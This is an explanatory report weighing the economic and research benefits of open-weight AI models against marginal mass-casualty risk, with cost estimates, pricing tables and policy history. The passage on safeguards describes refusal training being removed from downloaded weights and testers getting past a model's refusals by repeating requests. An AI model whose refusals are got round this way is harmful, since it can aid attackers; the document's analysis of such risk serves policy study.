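# Weighing the benefits of open-weight AI models against the risk of mass-casualty misuse

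## The decision and the quantities it depends on

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine the model's output. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights, run the model and alter it. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on computers that its developer or a licensed partner controls, and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A model with extensive knowledge of biology may help both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to start an epidemic. Once the developer has published the weights, it cannot stop the would-be attacker from using them. Deciding whether to publish therefore means weighing benefits that many people share every year against a small chance of a great many deaths.

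### What publishing the weights changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces the benefits and the dangers of open models to the same few properties. More people get access. Users can customise the model far more deeply than a closed developer allows, and they can run it on their own hardware, so a hospital or a bank does not have to send confidential records to an outside company. The developer can no longer withdraw the model or see what people do with it.

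Much of a closed developer's protection against misuse depends on seeing requests as they arrive. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, runs automated systems that screen queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A downloaded copy of a model runs without these protections. The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that such training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. When AISI tried hacking tasks on DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.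 People can also pass on a model after removing its safeguards, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed out in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), so only one person needs the skill to remove them.

Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. Users share instructions online for tricking the models into giving forbidden answers, and some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples), which can weaken its refusals. But a developer who discovers a bypass can patch the closed model or ban the user.

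Recall fails because people who already hold copies of a model can go on sharing them after a hosting site such as Hugging Face takes it down. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. Very large models are a partial exception. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026), and few people own hardware that can run it. Most would have to rent hardware from a cloud company, which could in principle notice what they were running. But Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is about a hundred times smaller, and a well-equipped personal computer can run it.

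### The calculation

A decision-maker can put both sides into a single sum of money per year:

net value = annual benefits − (added annual probability of catastrophe × deaths if it happens × value per death)

or, in symbols,

V = B − Δp × D × v

B is the yearly benefit of the release in dollars. Δp ("delta p") is the amount by which the release raises the chance of a mass-casualty attack in any one year, D is the number of people such an attack would kill, and v is the dollar value the decision-maker assigns to each death. Both B and Δp are differences between what happens with the release and whatever would have happened instead.

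The product of Δp and D is an *expected value*, which is the probability of each outcome times its size, added up over all possible outcomes. Suppose an attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill one million people. Expected deaths are then 1,000 a year. This is an average over a very long run of years, in nearly all of which nobody would die, while a million people would die in the rare year with an attack. Using a single D for a whole range of possible epidemics is a simplification that matters, because the rarest and largest ones can account for most of the average.

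Economists compare deaths with dollars using the *value of a statistical life*, which they infer from how much money people will give up to avoid small risks. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated since) sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Analysts apply it to regulations and investments that prevent fatalities. It fits an epidemic less well because it reflects what Americans will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, whereas an epidemic could kill a noticeable share of a population at once, in countries at every level of income.

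*Marginal risk* is the part of the danger that the release itself adds. Say that the yearly chance of an attack is 10 in 10,000 with the internet, laboratory manuals and existing models already available, and 13 in 10,000 once a new open model joins them. The marginal risk is 3 in 10,000. An analyst who entered 13 would charge the release with attacks that could have happened without it. With one million deaths per attack, the release adds 300 expected deaths a year, which at $14.2 million each come to $4.26 billion, and its benefits would have to exceed that. (Apart from the $14.2 million, the numbers in these examples are invented.)

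The same subtraction applies to the benefits, though people forget it more easily there. If a firm does $1 million of useful work a year with an open model, and could have done $900,000 of it with a closed model after paying the higher price, the open release is worth $100,000 a year to that firm.

### What would happen otherwise

Both differences depend on the alternative to open release, so anyone estimating them carefully has to specify it. Three alternatives come up in practice: the developer offers the same model only as a closed service, nobody offers the model at all, or a rival releases a similar one. Suppose people would get $10 billion a year of value from a model with open weights and $8 billion from the same model as a closed service. Suppose also that the yearly chance of an attack is 10 in 10,000 without the model, 11 with the closed service and 13 with open weights, and that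 an attack would again kill one million people.

| Alternative to open release | Added benefit per year | Added annual probability | Expected deaths per year | Net value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as a closed service | $2 billion | 2 in 10,000 | 200 | −$0.84 billion |
| No model | $10 billion | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | +$5.74 billion |
| Rival releases an equivalent model | about zero | about zero | about zero | about zero |

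The same release looks harmful, valuable or pointless depending on the row, although the model is the same in each. In this example the closed service is the best option, worth $6.58 billion a year more than having no model. Someone who compared open release only with having no model would miss this.

For a company that already sells access to its models, the natural comparison for an open release is its closed service. Users would have had the model anyway, so B excludes most of the headline benefit and counts only what openness adds: lower prices, privacy, customisation and outside scrutiny. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. An analyst has to look at how well the developer's filters and bans actually work, because poor ones shrink the difference in risk between open and closed releases.

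Comparing release with a world where the model doesn't exist makes sense if the developer would never run a commercial service, as with a university group, or if a rule is so strict that the developer would abandon the project. In this comparison, all the benefits people get from using the model count in favor of release, and any help it gives an attacker beyond what they could find elsewhere counts against it.

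People in the American debate most readily invoke the rival's release as the alternative, since Chinese companies publish most of the capable open models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that if American developers stopped releasing open models, Chinese models would spread anyway and the danger would grow. This is partly right, because one more release adds little harm if an equivalent model is coming regardless. But if the rival's model arrives three months later, all the benefit and harm in those months come from the first release, which gives a one-time net value of about $1.4 billion using the numbers above.

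Hedlin goes further and argues that American open models could make the world safer, because American researchers are better placed to develop safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and could share them. Sharing may help with developers who would adopt these safeguards, but it does much less to stop an attacker, who can choose the most permissive model available.

Under this comparison, two developers can each cite the other's coming release and conclude that their own adds no marginal risk, even though the two releases together add a risk that neither has counted. A government whose rule would bind both developers, or two governments negotiating a common rule, should instead compare what happens if both release with what happens if neither does. The rival's behaviour can also change. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping also called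 for security and controllability in the July 2026 speech that many took as a commitment to open releases. He concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these aims.

### A framework for marginal risk

Of the four quantities, Δp is the hardest to estimate, and early studies of misuse often did not isolate it. Kapoor and colleagues drew on threat modeling in computer security to set out six steps for analyzing any one kind of misuse.

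1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the kind of misuse, how it would happen, and who would do it with what resources, since a lone individual and a state-backed team have different needs.
2. Establish the existing risk. How often does this harm occur, or how likely is it, without open models?
3. Describe the existing defences, technical and legal. For email scams these include spam filters; for abusive imagery, criminal law.
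4. Look for evidence of added risk, given steps 2 and 3. A model that repeats what Wikipedia already contains adds little. The comparison may be with the present state of the world or with a hypothetical one, such as a closed release of the same model.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new, bearing in mind that defenders can use the models too.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including any forecast of how capable and how cheap models will become.

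The biological case shows why the second and fourth steps matter. By 2023 researchers had found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing pandemics. Critics replied that the same information was on the internet. Both claims were true, but the two sides disagreed about the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues added that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. If so, a model that supplies only information would raise Δp very little, while one that could coach a novice through practical work might raise it substantially.

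Kapoor and colleagues scored seven published studies against their steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to demonstrate an added risk. In their own analysis of two cases, they found that sexual images of real people, faked without consent, posed a considerable marginal risk and had no easy defence. They found a low marginal risk from automated searching for software flaws, assuming defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That second judgement is now less secure, because in April 2026 AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability since its testing began, though in closed models, and Anthropic has since published a warning about the hacking abilities of one open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

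The steps produce an estimate of Δp and an account of how far to trust it, but not a decision. Kapoor and colleagues say that the framework has no mechanism for trading benefits against risks, does not account for what society loses when a developer holds a model back, and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The formula above does weigh benefits against risks, but it needs a number for every term. B was no better known than Δp in early 2024, when the same paper described the size of the economic benefits as largely undocumented.

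### From the 2024 review to late 2026

The US government reached a similar view that year. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 called for a report on open-weight models, and NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, took comments from 332 respondents and published its findings in July 2024. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it considered restricting the release of weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, judging the evidence too thin to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA called quantifying the marginal risks and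 benefits "extremely difficult."

NTIA also saw a weakness in its plan. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released a model with the dangerous ability, and by then a restriction could not recall it. One partial remedy was to monitor the lag between closed and open models, because a danger that appears first in a closed model gives some warning. Commenters' estimates of this lag in 2024 ranged from about six months to a year and a half.

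The warning time now looks shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking ability in July, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months in October. Neither hacking figure can be applied to biology, and AISI cautions against that kind of inference from its results.

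With the lag this short, companies are now fighting publicly over limits. Fortune (2026) reported that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published an open letter on July 24, 2026, urging US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. By August 3, Microsoft, which hosts the letter, counted more than 270 signatories, including Google and OpenAI. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models lower costs, strengthen competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier and give defenders tools to match the attackers'. The last argument implies that Δp is smaller than it looks, or even negative, but the letter makes it about cybersecurity and does not mention biology. The letter also concedes that open models carry "real and distinct risks" because modified copies are hard to trace or reverse.

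Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes the company as the industry's clearest public sceptic. Both Anthropic and Nvidia have a commercial interest in their positions, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone running either kind of model. Their positions are still closer than the rhetoric suggests, since both opposed blanket bans in July, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported.

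American policy has so far leaned towards openness. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for evaluating advanced models but did not authorise mandatory licensing, and in August the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models even from that process (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

Some of the benefits advocates see in open models have no obvious dollar value. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for them is preventing a mass concentration of power. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a December 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy, defends them as a way for activists to resist authoritarian governments. Leaving such benefits out of B because they are hard to measure in effect values them at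 zero. Lower costs and stronger competition should be easier to measure, but the July letter gives no dollar figure for either.

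## Savings and competition from open models

Eight months before the July letter, economists Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech estimated that customers could save $24.8 billion a year by moving from closed models to open ones. American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, has since cited the figure in the debate over open models. The figure covers potential savings, most of which customers are not making. In the same study, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models were already saving their users only $350 million to $1.23 billion in 2025.

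### The price gap on OpenRouter

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, used data from OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of open and closed models with a single account. From May to September 2025, they recorded each model's price and its daily traffic in tokens, the word-sized pieces of text by which companies meter AI use. They also collected the models' scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU Pro (broader academic knowledge), LiveCodeBench (programming), and LM Arena (people's votes between two anonymous answers).

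The average price per million tokens, weighted by use, was $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open models, which is 87% less. The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed models on GPQA. Customers still sent roughly 80% of their tokens to closed models, which brought in about 96% of the revenue.

The price gap comes largely from competition between hosts. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5, while DeepSeek-V3 was sold by 16 companies, each of which could undercut the others. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Among open models, the number of hosts correlates only weakly with price (−0.23), so the main evidence for competition is the size of the gap between open and closed prices.

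Closed models also keep their lead only briefly. For each week, Nagle and Yue measured how long an open model took to match the best closed model's score. On GPQA, the lag averaged 27 weeks in the first half of 2024, 17 in the second half, and 13 in the first half of 2025.

### The simulated switch

Nagle and Yue call a closed model "dominated" in a given week if an open model on sale that week costs less and scores higher on a benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for instance, cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and scored higher on GPQA (0.75 to 0.67) and LiveCodeBench (0.52 to 0.46). Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more than Qwen 235B.

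The two economists then recalculated what customers would have spent that summer if every token sent to a dominated closed model had gone to a better and cheaper open one. Where several open models qualified, they tried choosing the one with the highest score, the lowest price, or the best ratio of score to price, and they ran the calculation separately for each benchmark. On average, 92% of the closed models, which handled 79% of the closed tokens, had a better and cheaper open alternative. Switching cut the average price from $1.72 to $0.50 per million tokens and raised scores by 14%. It saved between 57% and 80% of all spending on the site, depending on the benchmark and the selection rule, with a median of 70.6%.

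Much of the traffic went to older or smaller closed models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o-mini, which newer open models beat easily even though they trailed the frontier by three months.

OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market, so the last step was to scale up. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, had surveyed technical leaders at 150 companies and estimated that businesses spent $3.5 billion on access to language models in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. An exponential curve through those two totals gave $35.1 billion for the whole of 2025:

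$35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion

An exponential curve can fit any two totals exactly, so the fit does not show whether the curve is the right one. This curve implies that spending more than tripled from the first half of 2025 to the second. In an appendix, Nagle and Yue also fit a straight line, which puts the 2025 market at $21.2 billion, and a power law, which puts it at $24.9 billion. At the same 70.6%, the saving would be $15.0 billion or $17.6 billion. Their two other estimates of market size, based on Google's token counts and OpenAI's revenue, raise the saving to $30.2 billion and $42.6 billion.

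### Which figure fits which decision

Nagle and Yue also estimated the reverse case, in which users of open models switched to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. This would have raised total spending on OpenRouter by 1.0% to 3.5%, equivalent to $350 million to $1.23 billion a year across the whole market. The increase is small partly because open models brought in only about 4% of revenue, and partly because companies also sell cheap closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. The displaced users' bills would have risen by roughly 25% to 85%, far less than the sixfold difference in average prices would suggest.

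A government deciding whether to ban open models should start from the $350 million to $1.23 billion, because that is what users would have lost in 2025. The $24.8 billion is more useful to a government that wants to encourage switching, perhaps by testing open models and publishing the results, or by buying them for its own offices. A ban would also remove the option to switch later, but the value of that option depends on how many customers would ever have used it. If each death is valued at $14.2 million, the benefits offset 25 to 87 expected deaths a year on the smaller estimate and about 1,750 on the larger.

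Even the $24.8 billion depends only partly on open models. Nagle and Yue point out that customers could save some of it by switching to newer, cheaper closed models. Both estimates cover all open models together, so a single new release adds less.

Both calculations hold the prices of closed models fixed, so they leave out what may be the largest benefit of open models, which is that competition from them keeps those prices down. Closed models accounted for about $33.6 billion of the $35.1 billion market. If closed developers could charge 10% more without open competitors, to use an invented figure, their customers would pay an extra $3.4 billion a year for the same use, nearly three times the top of the range for lost savings. Nagle and Yue think open models probably do hold closed prices down, but they do not estimate by how much.

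Customers' savings can also overstate the gain to society, which advocates tend to overlook. When a customer pays $1.63 less per million tokens and a closed developer earns $1.63 less profit, society as a whole is no richer. Society gains when the work takes fewer resources, or when a lower price leads people to do useful work that they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a firm buys a billion tokens at $1.86 per million and would buy two billion at $0.23, and that serving them costs $0.23 per million either way. The firm saves $1,630 on the first billion, all of it at the seller's expense. It values the second billion at somewhere between the two prices, so it gains roughly $815 on those tokens at nobody's expense. A national government might still count the whole saving if its citizens were the customers and foreigners owned the seller, but the US government should not do so when American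 customers buy from American developers.

### Good and bad reasons to pay more

The simulated switch assumes that a customer who pays more for a lower benchmark score is making a mistake. After adjusting for price and scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones, so other factors clearly affect the choice. Customers may be acting out of habit or not know what is available, or they may value reliability or having an established company to hold responsible when something goes wrong. If they have good reasons, the $24.8 billion is roughly what they willingly pay for those advantages, and hardly any of it is waste. Nagle and Yue list explanations of both kinds and say that they cannot separate them with their data.

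Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, an article from MIT's business school, that Nagle accepts some reluctance to use open models as justified. Companies build software around the quirks of a particular model, and rebuilding it costs money that the estimate leaves out. Nagle considers other worries misconceptions, such as the belief that using an open model makes private data public.

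The test for dominance also favors open models. It uses one benchmark at a time, so an open model can "dominate" on science questions while being worse at programming, which may be what the customer is paying for. It also compares prices per token, although models differ in how many tokens they use for the same job. If an open model needed twice as many, its 87% price advantage would shrink to about 75%.

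The $24.8 billion figure is probably too low because it relies on OpenRouter data. People who sign up for a site for switching between models are likely to be more open to alternatives than most, so the wider market may use open models even less. But OpenRouter's data exclude organisations that run open models on their own machines, so the $350 million to $1.23 billion range leaves them out. A hospital that runs its own model for privacy may have more to lose from a ban than anyone in the data.

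Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, and so has a professional stake in the subject. The paper states this affiliation on its first page and includes the much smaller estimate, which is of little use to an advocate.

### Usage in 2026 and the cost of a ban

eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese models, most of them open, handled about 60% of the tokens that American companies used on the site by mid-2026, up from less than 10% a year earlier. Forkast gives a lower figure for business customers, a weekly peak of 46%. ITPro reports that the share of work going to leading providers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fell from 70% to 30% in a year. Fortune found that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in one week in June all came from Chinese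 companies.

A shift this fast suggests that many customers had no strong reason to stay with closed models in 2025. It also makes the $350 million to $1.23 billion range out of date, since many more people now have savings to lose. It is less clear how far the rest of the market has followed, because OpenRouter's users are mainly independent developers and startups watching their costs, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. Token counts also exaggerate the shift in spending, because the cheaper tokens gained share.

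When the US government considered restricting Chinese models in the summer of 2026, Yue estimated what a ban would cost. The South China Morning Post published the figures, and Sputnik Brasil's *EUA avaliam banir modelos chineses de IA aberta* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, summarises them. OpenRouter's users would pay about $2 billion more a year without Chinese models. Yue extended this estimate to the whole American economy and got between $3 billion and $12 billion, depending on how much the country relies on those models. Yue described the figures as approximations because use outside central platforms is hard to track.

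A rough check makes the $2 billion look plausible. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* puts OpenRouter's revenue at $140 million a year from a cut of roughly 5%, so its customers spend about $2.8 billion. If Chinese models process half the tokens and cost 60% to 90% less than what customers would use instead, replacing them would add $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion a year to that spending. That is the usual discount against the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

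The result depends on customers moving to expensive models, but in the 2025 exercise they moved to the cheapest closed model that was good enough, and the extra cost was tiny. Customers could also move to American open models, which would remain available under a ban on Chinese ones. Some would use less AI, which they would do only if they preferred that to paying the higher price. So $12 billion is a high estimate of what a ban on Chinese models would directly cost American users, and it does not measure the value of open models in general.

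People in the industry disagree about the size of the effect. Ben Cera, founder of the startup Polsia, said that moving to Chinese open models cut the company's monthly AI bill from $1.2 million to $100,000. Jaya Gupta of the investment firm Foundation Capital warned that a total ban could make demand for AI vanish quickly and bring down data-centre companies that had borrowed heavily. Steve Hou of Silicon Data thought the direct impact would be small because Americans still use Chinese models relatively little. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

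### Pressure on closed prices

AI prices have fallen quickly, but it is hard to say how much of the fall open models caused. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers. Prices halved about every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and about every 1.6 years in the middle tier. Flagship models, those above $5 per million input tokens, showed no steady decline. Nearly all open models cost less than $1 in 2025, so prices fell fastest where open competition was strongest. But small closed models compete in the same range and would have pushed prices down anyway.

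Du dates a change in the trend to May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 was released at $0.14 per million tokens. OpenAI launched GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 soon afterwards, which looks like a response, although OpenAI had already cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $10 in 2023 and cut it again to $5 in May 2024. Du also searched for the date with the strongest break and then tested it as if it had been fixed in advance, so the statistical evidence for the break is weaker than the p-value of 0.005 implies.

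Nagle and Yue found little sign that closed developers were marking down existing products, as prices within each family of models stayed fairly stable over the period they studied. Developers may be responding to competition by offering better models at the old price, which would benefit customers without lowering listed prices.

A more recent case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares it with DeepSeek R1, an open model released in January 2025. DeepSeek R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's comparable model cost $15. Kimi K3's price was much closer to those of its closed rivals. The last column below shows the cost of running one standard set of tests, which reflects how many tokens each model uses.

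| Model | Weights | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

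Kimi K3's input price was 70% below Claude Fable 5's, but its total bill was only 57% lower because it used about twice as many output tokens as the median model. It was also the slowest of the six models. Grok 4.5, a closed model that performed slightly worse, cost about a quarter as much to run on the tests. Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model, a 40% discount. The average discount in 2025 was 87%, although that figure covered models of every size. The largest gaps cited, such as the 89-fold one between DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, come from comparing a budget model with a flagship.

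The S&P 500 index of American shares fell by 1.5% around each release, but the effect on individual companies differed. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17%, because DeepSeek's low reported costs suggested that AI might need fewer chips than people had assumed. In July 2026 Nvidia lost 4.6%, and the steepest falls in Taboga's comparison were at two other Chinese developers of open models, Zhipu AI (35%) and MiniMax (17%). Futures contracts tied to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8%.

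In Taboga's interpretation, open models move profits around the industry without eliminating them. Large American companies are better protected because customers also pay them for things that weights do not provide, such as integration with other products and the capacity to serve millions of people. Moonshot itself had to pause new subscriptions when demand exceeded its computing capacity. The share prices are weak evidence because company earnings, a wider fall in chip stocks and an escalation of the war between the United States and Iran came on the same days in July. Taboga does not treat the prices as showing cause and effect. But they fit the expectation that a new open model mainly takes business from earlier open models. If so, most of its users were already paying low prices.

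### Margins and frontier research

Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, and others argued in July 2026 that open releases cut the profit margins that pay for frontier research. Developers spend heavily to train a leading model and recover the money by charging more than the model costs to run. Once a similar model is available with open weights, hosts that paid nothing for training can sell access to it for little more than the running cost. Customers save money now, but frontier developers have less to spend on the next model. If open developers learn from frontier models, they too will eventually have less to learn from. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which would make this problem worse.

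This argument matters for the savings estimates because most of the money customers would save would come out of closed developers' margins. If customers had made the entire simulated switch in 2025, closed developers would have lost at least $24.8 billion of about $33.6 billion in revenue. An advocate who claims savings on that scale cannot also claim that open models have no effect on research budgets.

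Evidence on how margins affect research is limited. Across 18 models, Du found that those that cost 1% more to train tended to be priced 0.43% higher, which is consistent with customers helping to pay for training. With so few models, the link is not statistically significant at the usual threshold when Du uses more cautious standard errors.

One reply is that competition gives companies a reason to do more research. Brookings, a think tank, argues that America's best answer to strong foreign competitors is to innovate faster, and that bans weaken the incentive to do so. American developers responded to Kimi K3 with a rush of new products, which offers some support for this view. Another reply is that margins have held up. Closed developers kept 96% of OpenRouter's revenue in mid-2025 despite much cheaper rivals, and use of their models kept growing after DeepSeek R1. But this evidence predates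 the move of many OpenRouter customers to Chinese models, and it is reassuring only to the extent that the savings stay small.

Even Anthropic, which has profit margins to protect, opposes a ban, and Fortune reported that Amodei called one protectionist and ineffective. Ball's argument is therefore better treated as a reason to lower the estimated benefits of open release than as a reason to prohibit it. Nobody has measured the size of that reduction, but it should be larger for an open model that matches the frontier than for one that competes with last year's budget models. Slower frontier research would also delay any new dangers it brings, which would partly offset the loss of research.

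### Why companies publish weights

Companies that develop open models also give up revenue. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to work out what these companies get in return. They combined data from Hugging Face with the models' documentation and built a two-stage model of the market. First, each company chooses how open to make its AI model. Outside developers then choose which AI model to build on, weighing quality, openness and the cost of use. The more developers adopt and adapt an AI model, the more the company learns for its next version, and a better version attracts more developers.

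Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that future benefits must cover the rest, mainly through what companies learn by watching others use and modify their models. This conclusion rests partly on the assumption that companies choose the level of openness that pays best over time, from which Jamison and Yu infer how large the future benefits must be to justify the choices they observe. A company that published weights for some other reason, such as government support or publicity, would therefore appear in their calculations to expect large gains from learning.

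The House Homeland Security Committee sees another motive in China. It describes open release as a strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese models, and says the money-making phase has begun. Whether the motive is learning or dependence, the developer is accepting losses now in the hope of a return later, and customers cannot count on equally generous terms for every new model. Kimi K3's input price is more than five times what DeepSeek charged for R1 eighteen months earlier.

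A developer can raise prices only on its future models, because any host can keep selling access to weights that are already public for little more than the cost of running them. Customers keep that saving for as long as the old model is good enough for their work.

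## Value to research, innovation and public scrutiny

A company that switches to a cheaper open model can see the saving on its bill. A university laboratory that studies the same model's inner workings pays nothing for the weights and sells nothing afterwards, so its benefit has no market price. The same is true of a charity that tests a model for bias, or a government that wants AI it can run without a foreign company's permission. Researchers have counted the papers that depend on open weights, and one economist has come close to measuring how a release affects the pace of research. Most of the figures used to support claims about innovation are for AI in general or open-source software, and there are no figures to support claims about political power.

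### Research that needs the weights

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, looked for work that researchers could not have done with a closed model. They chose eight families of open language models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 3, and reviewed the most-cited papers that named them in the title or abstract. Of about 550 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. Many of these used the weights in more than one way, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

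| Use | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on a small, specialised dataset | 67% | In limited form |
| Examination | Study the model's internal parameters and processes | 27% | In limited form |
| Compression | Shrink the model so that it runs on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Modification | Alter parts of the model, for example to handle longer texts | 16% | No |
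| Continued pretraining | Train the model on a large new body of text | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merge models, or join a text model to an image model | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Test how the model runs on different chips | 1% | No |

Miller and colleagues also reviewed about 200 papers on closed models. All 129 that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 relied on prompting, which means sending the model text and studying its replies. They needed a separate search to find eight papers that involved fine-tuning a closed model.

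The reviewers chose the papers in the table because the research needed model weights, so the shares do not show how much AI research would stop without access to weights. Much useful work needs only prompting. One team measured how accurately closed models express confidence in their own answers, and its method did not perform significantly worse than methods that use a model's internals.

Some of the work that did need weights has been influential. In 2022 university researchers redesigned how GPT-2 computes attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others, so that it used less memory and ran faster. Their paper has more than 2,000 citations, and at least seven other papers in the sample used the method. A 2021 Stanford paper, which has more than 4,000 citations, used GPT-2 to develop a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning. But both teams used a model from 2019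 when much stronger closed models existed, so their success is a better argument for having some open model to experiment on than for publishing the weights of the newest models.

### What privileged access could replace

A developer could give selected researchers much more access than the public gets without releasing the weights. Researchers studying a model's internals could send the developer their measurement code, and the developer could run it next to the weights and return the results. For retraining, the developer could accept larger datasets and unusual methods. Miller and colleagues agree that developers could in theory do this, but say companies keep access narrow to protect their intellectual property, competitive position and revenue. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service as their benchmark because it was more flexible than others. It accepted at most 512 megabytes of data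 and showed researchers only three summary measures of training progress. OpenAI had halved the data limit during the study.

Results from closed models are harder to repeat exactly. When a developer retires a version, nobody outside the company can check findings that depended on it. The developer could promise to keep old versions available, but researchers would have to trust it to do so. Researchers who tested GPT-4's mathematics through the ChatGPT website could not tell which version was answering or adjust how random its replies were. With downloaded weights, a second team can run the same file with the same settings. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open weights do not allow a full repeat of the training, which also requires the training data and code. None of the eight model families that Miller and colleagues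 studied came with its training data.

Another option is for a university or government to hold a copy of the weights in a secure facility and admit vetted researchers. These researchers could do most of what the table lists, but they could not take the model away to test it on a phone. Researchers who failed the vetting or lived in an excluded country would not be admitted. The arrangement would need the developer's cooperation or a law that compelled it.

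### How much science uses open models

Across science, most researchers who use AI models choose open ones, but these are usually small and several years old. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, linked 1,629 foundation models (large pretrained models adaptable to many tasks) to 522,248 papers that cite them. They used a language model to sort the citations into passing mentions, unmodified use and customisation, and corrected for the sorting errors they found. In 2024, 1.1% of all scientific publications used a foundation model unchanged and another 0.3% customised one.

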